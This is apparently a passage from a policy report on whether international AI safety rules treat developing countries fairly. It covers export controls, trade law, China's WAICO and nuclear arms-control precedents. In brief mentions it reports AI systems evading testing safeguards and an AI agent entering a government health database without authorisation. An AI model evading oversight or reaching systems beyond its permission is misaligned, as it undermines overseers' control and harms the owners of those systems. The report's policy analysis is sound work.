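If a Nairobi company needs a certificate and all the approved laboratories are in rich countries, it must pay foreign fees, wait for a slot abroad and perhaps show its model to evaluators with ties to competitors. Those evaluators may not speak its customers' languages. A brief from the UN's scientific panel on AI found that models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African ones and Caribbean creoles, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). A test in English could therefore miss safety problems while also acting as a trade barrier.

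Governments could avoid much of this by accepting results from any competent laboratory and helping set up more of them. Signatories of the Paris Call agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and create a shared public repository, which would spare small developers some of the work.

### Market access as leverage

According to allAfrica, Macron argued in a video message to the AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November that agreeing to the principles of the Paris Call should be a condition for access to markets. By then, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call. Only one of the first nine governments to sign, Sierra Leone's, was from a low-income country.

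allAfrica's one-sentence account of the proposal does not specify which markets would close or who would judge compliance. The Call asks frontier developers to disclose known risks, support independent evaluation where appropriate and build in ways to shut their models down. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the text lacks effective enforcement. Making market access conditional on compliance would provide that enforcement, but because the principles are vague, it would also give officials in rich markets a lot of discretion over who gets in.

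The measure could still help poor countries. If the EU made American companies install reliable shutdown mechanisms, Barbados might get safer models without having to negotiate for them. Mottley wants buyers to have a similar power. Asked whether Barbados should be able to cut off a frontier model in an emergency, she said that this "has to be a condition of the sale". But Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, and a company that disliked the condition could leave. Unlike large markets, small ones mostly have to accept suppliers' terms unless they bargain together with their neighbours.

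### How much of the worry survives the replies?

One reply to the charge of protectionism is that most frontier rules would not apply to developers in poor countries, since hardly any of them work near the frontier. For example, a rule that applied only to frontier models from companies with revenue above $500 million would exempt almost every developer in Africa.

A second reply is that safety helps poor countries adopt AI. *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, a Brookings commentary (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025), argues that people use technology they trust and that investors prefer predictable rules. It cites M-PESA, Kenya's mobile-payment service, whose security and institutional backing reassured users, and a 2022 ransomware attack that cost Costa Rica about 2.4% of its annual GDP. It also says cybercrime cost African countries $4.12 billion,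 or 10% of GDP, in 2021, but these figures cannot both be right, because $4.12 billion is closer to 0.15% of the continent's GDP.

The argument is persuasive about local security and local testing, but less so about rules made elsewhere. M-PESA, a Kenyan mobile money service, started in 2007 with a letter of no objection from Kenya's central bank, years before the country had a full law on such services. Regulators watched it closely but did not require it to meet a foreign standard first, so the example supports supervision that fits local conditions more than it supports licensing.

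The complaint about fixed costs mostly doesn't apply if a rule has a sensible threshold. It is valid if the threshold is very low, as with the compute limits that would cover university laboratories. The complaint about foreign testing also doesn't apply for now if only frontier developers need the tests, but it would matter to India or Brazil within a few years if their companies approached the frontier.

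The first reply does nothing to rebut the charge that limits on open weights are protectionist, because those limits burden users rather than developers. The second may not rebut it either, since a hospital that cannot inspect or host its own model has less reason to trust it. The charge also holds against compute limits that exempt existing models, at least for countries that want to train large models, and against conditional market access until someone defines the conditions.

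### A test from world trade law

A government can have several motives for a rule, and they are hard to prove, so trade lawyers examine how the rule works. World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements let governments restrict trade to protect health, safety or the environment, but not as a cover for protectionism. Three questions from those agreements are useful for judging AI safety rules.

*Is the rule necessary?* A technical regulation must not restrict trade more than necessary to meet a legitimate aim, taking into account the risks of failing to meet it. The regulation fails this test if a less trade-restrictive measure would work as well and governments could reasonably use it.

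A rule can be neutral in its wording and still discriminate unfairly in its effect. In 2009 the United States banned clove cigarettes, which came mostly from Indonesia, but allowed menthol ones, which American companies made. Indonesia won its case at the World Trade Organization in 2012, because both kinds attracted young smokers.

Trade rules that require measures to rest on evidence are strictest for food and for animal and plant health. In 1998 the EU lost a case over its ban on hormone-treated beef because it had not based the ban on a proper risk assessment. Governments may act provisionally when evidence is insufficient, but they must seek more evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time. That exception suits frontier AI, where waiting for conclusive evidence of a catastrophe would defeat the purpose of safety rules.

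These questions are more useful for judging safety rules than for predicting what a court would decide. The WTO agreement on technical regulations covers goods, and a model that people use over the internet is probably a service, for which the rules are looser. Governments can also invoke national security, as they do for export controls. The WTO's appeals body stopped hearing new cases in December 2019, after the United States blocked appointments to it.

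The mandatory pre-deployment testing in the Call for Control is probably necessary for frontier models, because a fine after release cannot undo a serious cyberattack or recall published weights. There is also some evidence of danger, since the Call refers to recent AI systems that evaded testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Whether the rule discriminates depends on details that the Call leaves open. It would not discriminate if capability triggered the tests and governments accepted results from any competent laboratory, but it would if they accepted only results from their own laboratories. A government that extended the same tests to a small Swahili model would find it hard to show that the tests were necessary or that there was evidence of danger.

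Macron's market-access condition, as reported, does worse because it isn't necessary for safety. Signing an agreement does not make a model safe, and a developer that declined to sign could still pass every relevant test. Requiring the tests themselves would be less restrictive and more effective.

A WTO dispute over shrimp is a close precedent on discrimination. The United States had banned shrimp from countries that did not require nets to have devices that let sea turtles escape, and India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the ban. In 1998 the WTO's appeals body accepted the aim of protecting turtles but ruled against the way the United States applied the ban. American officials had given Caribbean countries three years to adapt but the complainants only about four months. They had also negotiated seriously with some countries and not others, and insisted on essentially the American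 method. The United States then agreed to accept other methods that worked as well, and offered help with the technology. Malaysia challenged the revised policy, but the United States won in 2001 and kept its ban.

France and its partners could fix Macron's proposal in much the same way. They could admit any frontier model that met the safety aims, even if its developer had not signed in Paris, and give newcomers time and technical help to comply. They would also need to give evidence for each requirement, which should be easier for shutdown mechanisms than for the Call's broad language on internal governance.

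## How do export controls and US–China rivalry affect trust?

The United States has restricted exports of AI chips since October 2022, for national security reasons rather than AI safety. The controls still matter to an AI safety agreement because some proposals would use similar controls to enforce one. Under the MIRI draft, for instance, members would refuse to sell AI chips to states that did not join. A government considering such a proposal can look at how Washington has used chip controls so far.

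### From a ban on China to three tiers

The first controls required companies to get a licence before selling the most advanced American AI chips to China. A year later the US Commerce Department extended the requirement to more than 40 other countries, including Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, partly because Chinese buyers could get chips through them. Third countries could conclude that a measure against China might also restrict them, regardless of their own conduct.

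In January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, the department went much further with its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) explains that the framework required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world and also covered the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. Its exceptions divided countries into three tiers.

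| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 allies: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom | Almost unrestricted |
| 2 | Most other countries, including India, Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Israel, Poland and Switzerland | A quota of about 50,000 H100s per country for 2025–2027, with exceptions |
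| 3 | Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran, the DR Congo and Zimbabwe | Officials would normally refuse a licence |

The second-tier quota was about half the number of H100s that xAI installed in one Memphis data centre in 2024. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s did not count towards the quota, so it would hardly have affected universities and most startups. A government could also double its quota by aligning its technology security policies with Washington's.

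No developing country was in the top tier, but Israel, Poland and Switzerland were not in it either. The tiers therefore reflected alignment with American security policy more than wealth. The DR Congo and Zimbabwe were in the bottom tier because of arms embargoes unrelated to AI.

Under the rule, an approved cloud company based in the top tier could put up to 7% of its computing power in any one second-tier country without counting toward that country's quota. For a company with a million H100s, this would be 70,000 chips, more than the whole quota for Kenyan buyers. A Kenyan official could reasonably infer that the US government was happy for Kenyans to use advanced AI as long as Americans or their allies owned the chips. The rule had a security reason, since American officials can police an American company more easily than a foreign one, but it would also have brought those companies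 a lot of business.

### Bargaining replaces the tiers

The quotas never took effect. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told enforcement officials to ignore it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies. Like the rule's foreign critics, it also said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by demoting them to second-tier status.

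Access to chips then depended in large part on individual deals. In November 2025 the department allowed G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each. Both countries had promised to invest in the United States on a scale that Kenya and Bangladesh cannot match, with the Emirates alone promising $1.4 trillion over ten years.

The administration also bargained over sales to China, the country the controls were meant to restrain. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales there. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of a stronger chip, the H200, in return for 25%. To outsiders, the US appears to be selling exemptions from its own security limits. These deals probably make other governments doubt American motives more than the tiers did, because the tiers at least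 applied published criteria.

### The rules since November 2026

The current rules took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the main changes:

- Data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, including China, come under a new licence requirement for their advanced chips.
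- Sales to the groups of countries that needed licences before 2025 need them again. These groups have long included Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Pakistan and Egypt.
- Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence too, because American officials see a risk that chips will be diverted from there.

*Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an article for investors, reports that the Commerce Department formally repealed the 2025 rule at the same time. Most of Africa and Latin America now face looser controls than they would have under the rule's tiers. A Kenyan or Nigerian company can buy chips with no national quota and, ordinarily, no licence.

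In the five newly listed countries, however, the rule exempts sales to buyers with American headquarters or an American parent company if the exporter reports the sale. If Microsoft and a Malaysian company build neighbouring data centres, only the Malaysian company's supplier needs a licence. This repeats the 2025 preference for American owners, but in fewer countries.

The Commerce Department also gave the five governments only four days to prepare between announcing the rule on 15 November and enforcing it. The shrimp exporters who beat the United States at the WTO had complained about getting four months. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to a scandal over Jensen Huang, who had recently resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. A Thai or Brazilian official could therefore infer that access to chips may depend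 on American political events unrelated to their own country.

The security case is nevertheless good. The Commerce Department's export control bureau argues that companies can now circumvent existing controls by using restricted chips remotely, through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). A ban on shipments to China achieves little if a Chinese developer can rent the same chips in Malaysia. Physical smuggling is also a serious problem, judging by Epoch AI's estimate that it supplied about a third of China's compute. Huang told the Senate in December 2026 that he now believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to PBS News.

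This case supports checking who uses the chips, wherever they are. It also gives some support to the exemption for American owners, who have more to lose from breaking American law. But a Malaysian company that let inspectors in and identified its customers might be just as safe. An exemption open to any company that met those conditions would build more trust than one limited to American owners, and would perhaps protect security as well.

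### When Washington withdraws a model

Chip controls work slowly because buyers keep the chips they already have, but controls on models can take effect overnight. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models. Customers did not regain access until 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes these events and adds that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order of the same month disclaimed any licensing requirement, but as the article's title indicates, the government has something close to one in practice.

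Nothing suggests that the order was aimed at developing countries. The administration had been fighting with Anthropic for months, and Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, notes that the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Foreign users were affected only incidentally, but that is hardly more reassuring than being targeted. A ministry in Ghana that had built a tax system on one of the models would have lost access to the model for 19 days over a dispute in which Ghana had no part. It would also have had less recourse than an American customer, who could sue the government or vote against it.

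Losing access to a model for 19 days does modest practical harm, since a user could switch to an older model or an open-weight one. But an AI safety agreement might require this same power to withdraw a model quickly after someone discovers a dangerous flaw. The June episode makes it harder to persuade foreign governments that the US government would use the power only for safety.

Companies have also decided for themselves who may use a dangerous model. In April 2026 Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of its hacking ability. Instead, through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so they could secure their software. The launch partners Anthropic named were American companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used free software. None of them was from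 a developing country. Anthropic also gave access to about 40 other organisations that maintain important software.

There were good reasons for caution. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, although the practical gain in finding them was unclear. A general release would have given attackers the same tool as defenders. The exclusion was also short, since Anthropic launched a model of the same class for everyone on 9 June, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

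People in developing countries benefited indirectly, since a Kenyan bank that runs Linux or Windows receives the same security fixes as an American one. But a mobile-money operator in Nairobi also runs locally written code, which none of the named partners had a reason to check. If companies keep releasing models this way, they could give early access to some national cybersecurity teams in poorer countries. This would risk leaks, though perhaps no more than giving access to dozens of private organisations.

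### The American offer

The United States wants to sell its technology widely, even as it restricts some buyers. A July 2025 executive order promotes the export of complete packages of American chips, cloud services, models and applications. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* explains that the administration hopes to set global standards through this trade instead of through international institutions, and that the order's stated aims include keeping American technology dominant.

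American officials have consistently opposed international control of AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. A year later he told the Council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). He was speaking at the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The day before that meeting, Trump told the General Assembly that international oversight of AI was a "globalist scheme", Roytburg reports.

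A developing country may still find the American offer attractive, because it includes many of the best models and chips and doesn't require buyers to accept an international regulator. India, which wants to develop models in line with its own goals, might welcome that freedom. But the offer doesn't address the complaint that poorer countries have no say. Customers can choose among American products, but they have no influence over which models American companies build or when Washington withdraws them.

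### China's offer and WAICO

At the same Council meeting, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, addressed that complaint by defending every country's right to choose its own AI technology and calling for developing countries to have more representation, according to *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), a report from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that he also warned against "digital hegemony" by major powers. In November, five days after the new chip rule took effect, he told the Council that states should avoid "overstretching the concept of national security", according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026).

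China offers other countries an institution to join, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Eight more signed at the end of that month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). China became the first member to ratify the agreement, on 6 November. WAICO had 38 founding members by then, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

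SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, an article from a European project that monitors Chinese standards, lists 37 members of WAICO: 16 in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, 5 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 3 in Europe. They include Indonesia, Pakistan, Vietnam, Brazil, Ethiopia, Kenya and South Africa, but not India, Nigeria, Mexico, Saudi Arabia or the UAE. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the members account for nearly half the world's population. The true share is closer to 40%, and more than two-fifths of those people live in China.

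A council of members makes WAICO's decisions, and a secretariat carries them out. WAICO's three priorities are capacity building, matching suppliers of AI with countries that need it, and supporting the UN's work. On safety, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) says the aim is to develop AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", and SESEC mentions reducing risks. Neither source describes a duty to test models, report incidents, limit training or admit inspectors. By those accounts, WAICO isn't an AI safety agreement in the sense used in this report, and joining it would not make a Chinese frontier model safer.

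WAICO responds best to the complaint about priorities. Its programme is mostly about getting AI to countries that lack it, and many governments want this more than rules on frontier models. At the Shanghai conference where China launched the organisation, Mongolia's former president Nambaryn Enkhbayar said that governance "is not about regulating at the very beginning", as Chen (2026), in *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*, reports. (SESEC's list does not include Mongolia.)

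The promises so far are small. President Xi Jinping pledged 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Spread across the more than 130 countries of the G77, that would be seven or eight places per country each year. The pledge at least includes a number that other governments can check, unlike the offers of help in the General Assembly's resolution on capacity building.

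China is exploiting distrust at least as much as it is addressing it. It also restricts exports when that suits it. In October 2025 it announced controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics, that covered even some foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese material. It suspended them the following month in a truce with Washington. Chinese companies would also benefit if WAICO's matching service led members to buy Chinese systems. SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, and leaves open whether members will adopt Chinese-led standards. If members voted down a Chinese proposal, that would be good evidence that they have a real say.

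Members do not seem to treat WAICO as a bloc. Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan joined it in July, then in September signed the Finnish–Norwegian call for mandatory testing, which China did not sign. They may be taking training from one group and safety commitments from the other, which would be sensible if they don't fully trust either.

There is also little sign so far that the United States punishes countries for joining WAICO. Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil had joined four months before the United States put them on its new licence list, and officials there may suspect a connection. But Singapore and Thailand are on the list without having joined, while Kenya and South Africa joined and are not on it. Diversion risk explains the list better than WAICO membership does, at least for the Asian countries.

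### The US–China talks

Despite these opposing positions at the UN, the two powers have begun to deal directly with each other. After Trump met Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Center on International Cooperation calls this a narrow deal, but it could still be useful if, for example, an AI agent attacked a Chinese power company and Beijing had to work out quickly whether the US government was responsible.

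The US and Chinese leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said AI should remain "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks contained this commitment. The commitment would go beyond the position Biden and Xi took in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons.

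Neither leader has described the guardrails, so other governments cannot yet judge them. Their remarks at the Security Council, days before the September meeting, give some idea of what they might want. Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Garseedah Brown II, argued that the Council should not wait for a collapse before organising collective defences, and warned against both too much and too little regulation, The News International reports. Pakistan's warning about gatekeeping at the same session would apply especially to a limit that two governments negotiated in private.

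A bilateral channel also leaves out the victims of many incidents. On the day of that Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database. Australia said it had learned of the intrusion only months later, according to The News International. If a close American ally waits that long for a warning, Zambia is unlikely to get one sooner from a channel that connects only Washington and Beijing. The two governments could partly fix this with little effort by promising to notify any state whose systems an AI agent has entered.

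## What do nuclear, chemical and biological arms control show about unequal treaties?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is a precedent for two rival powers drafting a treaty and offering it to everyone else. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote the text jointly, and the UN General Assembly endorsed it in June 1968. It gives five countries a status that no other member can obtain, yet almost every country has joined. The chemical and biological weapons conventions instead ban those weapons for all members. Comparing the three treaties gives some idea of how much the inequality itself matters.

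### The nuclear bargain

UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the text as the UN's disarmament office publishes it, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China qualify. India, which first tested in 1974, could join only by giving up its weapons. The main articles are:

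- **Article I** forbids the five to hand nuclear weapons to anyone or to help a state without them to make them.
- **Article II** commits all other members not to make or acquire nuclear weapons.
- **Article III** makes those other members accept safeguards, which are inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), on all their peaceful nuclear material. The five have no such duty.
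- **Article IV** recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. Members that can help others develop it must do so, with consideration for developing areas.
- **Article VI** commits every member to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on disarmament.

The five also have a veto over amendments, while any member can leave on three months' notice.

The two sides of this bargain differ in precision as well as content. A country that renounces nuclear weapons does so on the day it joins, and inspectors can check that it complies. Article VI sets no deadline, number of warheads or penalty. Non-nuclear members therefore had to keep their side first and trust the five nuclear-weapon states to keep theirs later, much as a poor state would if it accepted AI testing duties now in return for a pledge of future help.

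### What India said and what it wanted

India made the best-known case against the treaty. Its diplomats objected that the draft did nothing to stop the five nuclear powers from building more weapons and placed inspectors only in other countries, according to *NPT@50*, an issue brief from IDSA, a government-funded think tank in New Delhi. They called the disarmament clause an "imperfect obligation with no sanction behind it". One Indian delegate described an American plan to sell peaceful nuclear explosions to other countries as "atomic apartheid". The UN General Assembly approved the treaty by 95 votes to 4, and India was among the 21 countries that abstained.

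India's complaint has changed little since. Ajit Kumar Panja, a junior foreign minister, told parliament in 2000 that the five recognised nuclear-weapon states had turned their special responsibility to disarm into a "permanent special right" to keep their weapons (Panja, in *Regarding Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) Review Conference*). India had nuclear weapons by then. *Statement by Ambassador Anupam Ray in the Thematic Debate on Nuclear Weapons* (Ray, 2025) still called for universal and non-discriminatory disarmament.

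Government papers from April 1968 make India's position look less principled. They suggest that India had decided against signing before the joint draft reached the negotiators. China had tested a nuclear bomb in 1964, and Indian officials wanted to keep the option of building one. A committee of senior officials told the delegation to vote for stronger disarmament clauses while saying that the clauses did not go far enough. M.A. Husain, the diplomat who advised the government, privately thought it hard to justify demanding disarmament in a treaty about the spread of weapons. He still recommended continuing to demand it, because the demand gave India a justification for not signing.

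So a fairer treaty that the superpowers could have accepted would probably not have won India over. This doesn't make the objection wrong. Many countries with no interest in a bomb shared it, joined anyway and spent the next decades trying to hold the five recognized nuclear-weapon states to Article VI.

### A club of suppliers

India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor and heavy water from the United States. In response, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger authorised secret talks among nuclear exporters. According to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014), his advisers offered him a large, public conference or a small, discreet one, and he chose the small one. The seven founders of what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France,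 West Germany, Japan and Canada.

French officials worried that countries without a nuclear industry would see the Nuclear Suppliers Group as a "cartel" of "haves", and they were right. The group's first guidelines called for restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, which can produce both reactor fuel and bomb material. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains no such limit, so a developing country that had signed it and admitted inspectors could still find that exporters had privately agreed not to sell it the technology. France helped write the guidelines but had not signed the treaty.

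The suppliers had a good reason, though, because an enrichment plant can pass every inspection and still let its owner make bomb material soon after leaving the treaty. The group also admitted more countries over time. It has 48 members, including Argentina, Brazil, Mexico, South Africa and China, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance* (2022). Any exporter of the listed goods can apply, but every existing member must agree to admit it.

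The Nuclear Suppliers Group did more damage in 2008 when, under strong American pressure, it exempted India from one of its main rules. The group normally refuses to sell reactors and fuel to a non-nuclear state unless the buyer puts all its nuclear facilities under IAEA inspection, a condition NPT members had endorsed in 1995. Squassoni (2008) called the decision a serious blow to the non-proliferation regime because India gained many of the treaty's rights without its responsibilities. Egypt, a treaty member without nuclear weapons, must open every nuclear facility to inspection to buy a reactor, while India can buy one and keep its military facilities closed.

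The exemption rewarded one country that Washington wanted as a partner instead of setting conditions that others could meet. Its defenders could reply that India was never going to disarm, and that the deal at least brought more of its civilian reactors under inspection. In 2016, India and Pakistan both sought to join the group. China held up India's bid and called for criteria that would apply to every state outside the NPT. After decades of condemning the division of states into two classes, India was asking to join the upper one, which fits Cai and Guan's warning that the strongest developing countries may not represent the rest.

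### Making the treaty permanent

The NPT had an initial term of 25 years, after which a majority of members would decide whether to extend it for a fixed period, for several periods or forever. When the decision came up in 1995, many non-aligned countries feared that a permanent treaty would let the five recognized nuclear-weapon states keep their weapons permanently too (Kimball and Rydell, 2020, *The NPT in 1995*).

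du Preez (2026), in *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference*, gives an insider's account. South Africa had dismantled a small arsenal of its own before joining in 1991. Its diplomats first considered periods of 15 years, each of which would need a positive vote to begin. This would have let other countries withhold their votes if the five did not disarm. Deputy President Thabo Mbeki instead decided that the treaty was too important to put at risk, and that South Africa should support permanence alongside a set of disarmament principles.

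Nobody knows whether an indefinite extension would have won a direct vote. Canada collected signatures for it from 103 of the 175 delegations but kept the list private. Two advocacy groups that studied public statements found only 63 to 73 delegations in favour of an unconditional, indefinite extension. Du Preez says that many signatories had no instructions from their capitals and would probably have voted differently in public.

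The conference avoided a vote by agreeing on a package. The treaty became permanent, and in return members got tougher reviews, a list of disarmament goals and a resolution backing a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. According to UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, Arab states say they agreed because of the resolution. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, thought that without these additions possibly a third of the members would not have agreed.

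| Promise in 1995 | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Finish a nuclear test ban by September 1996 | Negotiators met the deadline, but the treaty is not in force and the United States has not ratified it |
| Negotiate a ban on producing bomb material | Substantive talks never got going |
| Pursue "systematic and progressive" cuts in arsenals | Large US and Russian cuts, then the last treaty limiting them expired in February 2026 |
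| Work towards a weapons-free Middle East | No such zone exists |

The record in the third row is better than critics usually acknowledge. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has roughly 12,000 now. However, most of the cuts came from deals between Washington and Moscow that no other member could enforce, and several nuclear-armed states are now expanding their arsenals.

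Du Preez concedes that the other members lost leverage when the treaty became permanent, but doubts that renewable terms would have worked better. With a 25-year term, members would have had to agree on another extension at the 2022 conference, where they could not even agree on a closing document. The treaty could have ended during the war between Russia and Ukraine.

### The ban treaty and the 2026 review

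Impatience with the five recognised nuclear-weapon states led 122 countries to adopt a separate Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017. It bans the weapons for all its members, which fully meets the objection about two classes of state. By its first review conference in late 2026, 101 states backed it (Perera, 2026, *TPNW First Review Conference 2026*). No nuclear-armed state has signed, so the treaty has not removed any warheads so far.

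The NPT review conference ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, for the third time in a row. The immediate cause was a sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the United States insisted on keeping the sentence. Iran rejected it and also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw no possible compromise and did not put the text to a decision.

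Analysts disagree about the cause of the failure. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that three conferences each broke down over one regional issue: the Middle East in 2015, Ukraine in 2022 and Iran in 2026. *A Broken Bargain* (2026), by the British think tank BASIC, instead blames a structural imbalance, in which pressure not to acquire weapons continues while disarmament stalls. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames both the Iran war and the five nuclear-weapon states' resistance to serious talks on disarmament.

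Goodman's explanation fits the final days better. The United States said it had been ready to accept the last draft. Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, South Africa, Ireland and New Zealand complained afterwards that the five had been less flexible than everyone else. But their dissatisfaction did not stop the document.

BASIC's explanation fits the draft better. The five disagreed about almost everything else, but they worked together to remove specific commitments. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that the passages removed or weakened included the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not mean possessing the weapons indefinitely. In 1995, the main fear had been that it would. *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) found that divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful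 uses remained in November 2026.

### Why almost everyone stayed

Despite this, the NPT has 191 members by the UN's count, which includes North Korea although it announced its withdrawal in 2003. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. *Review of The Hegemon's Tool Kit* recalls that President Kennedy feared up to 20 countries might one day develop nuclear weapons, but only nine have them now. The NPT is not the only reason for the difference, since most countries never had the means or the wish to build a bomb. But Sweden, South Korea, Taiwan, Argentina and Brazil had weapons programmes or serious ambitions, gave them up, and must now accept inspections.

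The simplest reason for a country to stay in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is security. A country that renounces nuclear weapons accepts inspections of its own facilities, but its neighbours' facilities are inspected too. South Africa's foreign minister told the 1995 conference that criticism of the treaty's inequities was valid, but that members should not undermine the security it provides. A country with no weapons programme also gave up little by joining, because it did not plan to build nuclear weapons.

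Pressure matters more in the difficult cases. In *Slow but Successful US Promotion of the NPT*, Gibbons (2022) examines how Japan, Indonesia, Egypt and Cuba came to join the treaty, and considers American diplomacy and policy decisive. Gibbons argues that the United States persuaded friendly governments with little effort, offered inducements to more reluctant ones, and threatened hostile ones. According to a summary from Harvard's Belfer Center, closer affiliation with the American-led order was associated with stronger commitment to non-proliferation across many countries.

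That correlation is weaker evidence than the case studies. Gibbons measures how far a state belongs to the American order partly by how closely its preferences match Washington's, and a government that shares those preferences may oppose the spread of nuclear weapons without any persuasion. Sukin's (2023) review of Gibbons's book, *The Hegemon's Tool Kit*, raises other difficulties. Israel is close to the United States but never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. South Korea, an ally, probably joined in the 1970s because Washington threatened to withdraw military support, although in Gibbons's theory the United States threatens only adversaries. The Soviet Union brought in its own allies, and Mexico helped make the bargain attractive to others.

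The 1995 extension of the NPT shows how hard it is to tell whether a state agreed under pressure or from conviction. *The Hard-Fought Battle for NPT Extension* (Gibbons, 2022) describes a major American effort to persuade every member. President Clinton wrote to Nelson Mandela in February 1995. Du Preez insists that the letter had no direct influence on South Africa's position, and that Mbeki saw freedom from nuclear annihilation as a human right. Du Preez was present, but South African diplomats have an obvious reason to prefer that account.

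Technical aid is the third possible reason. The IAEA's technical cooperation programme helps members with reactors and with other uses of nuclear science, such as cancer treatment and crop breeding. Countries tend to receive more of this aid when they sit on the agency's governing board or after they make significant non-proliferation concessions, so it seems to work partly as a reward. The aid is probably too small to explain why any country gave up a serious weapons programme, but it may have given countries that never wanted a bomb a reason to join sooner.

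### Did peaceful help spread the bomb?

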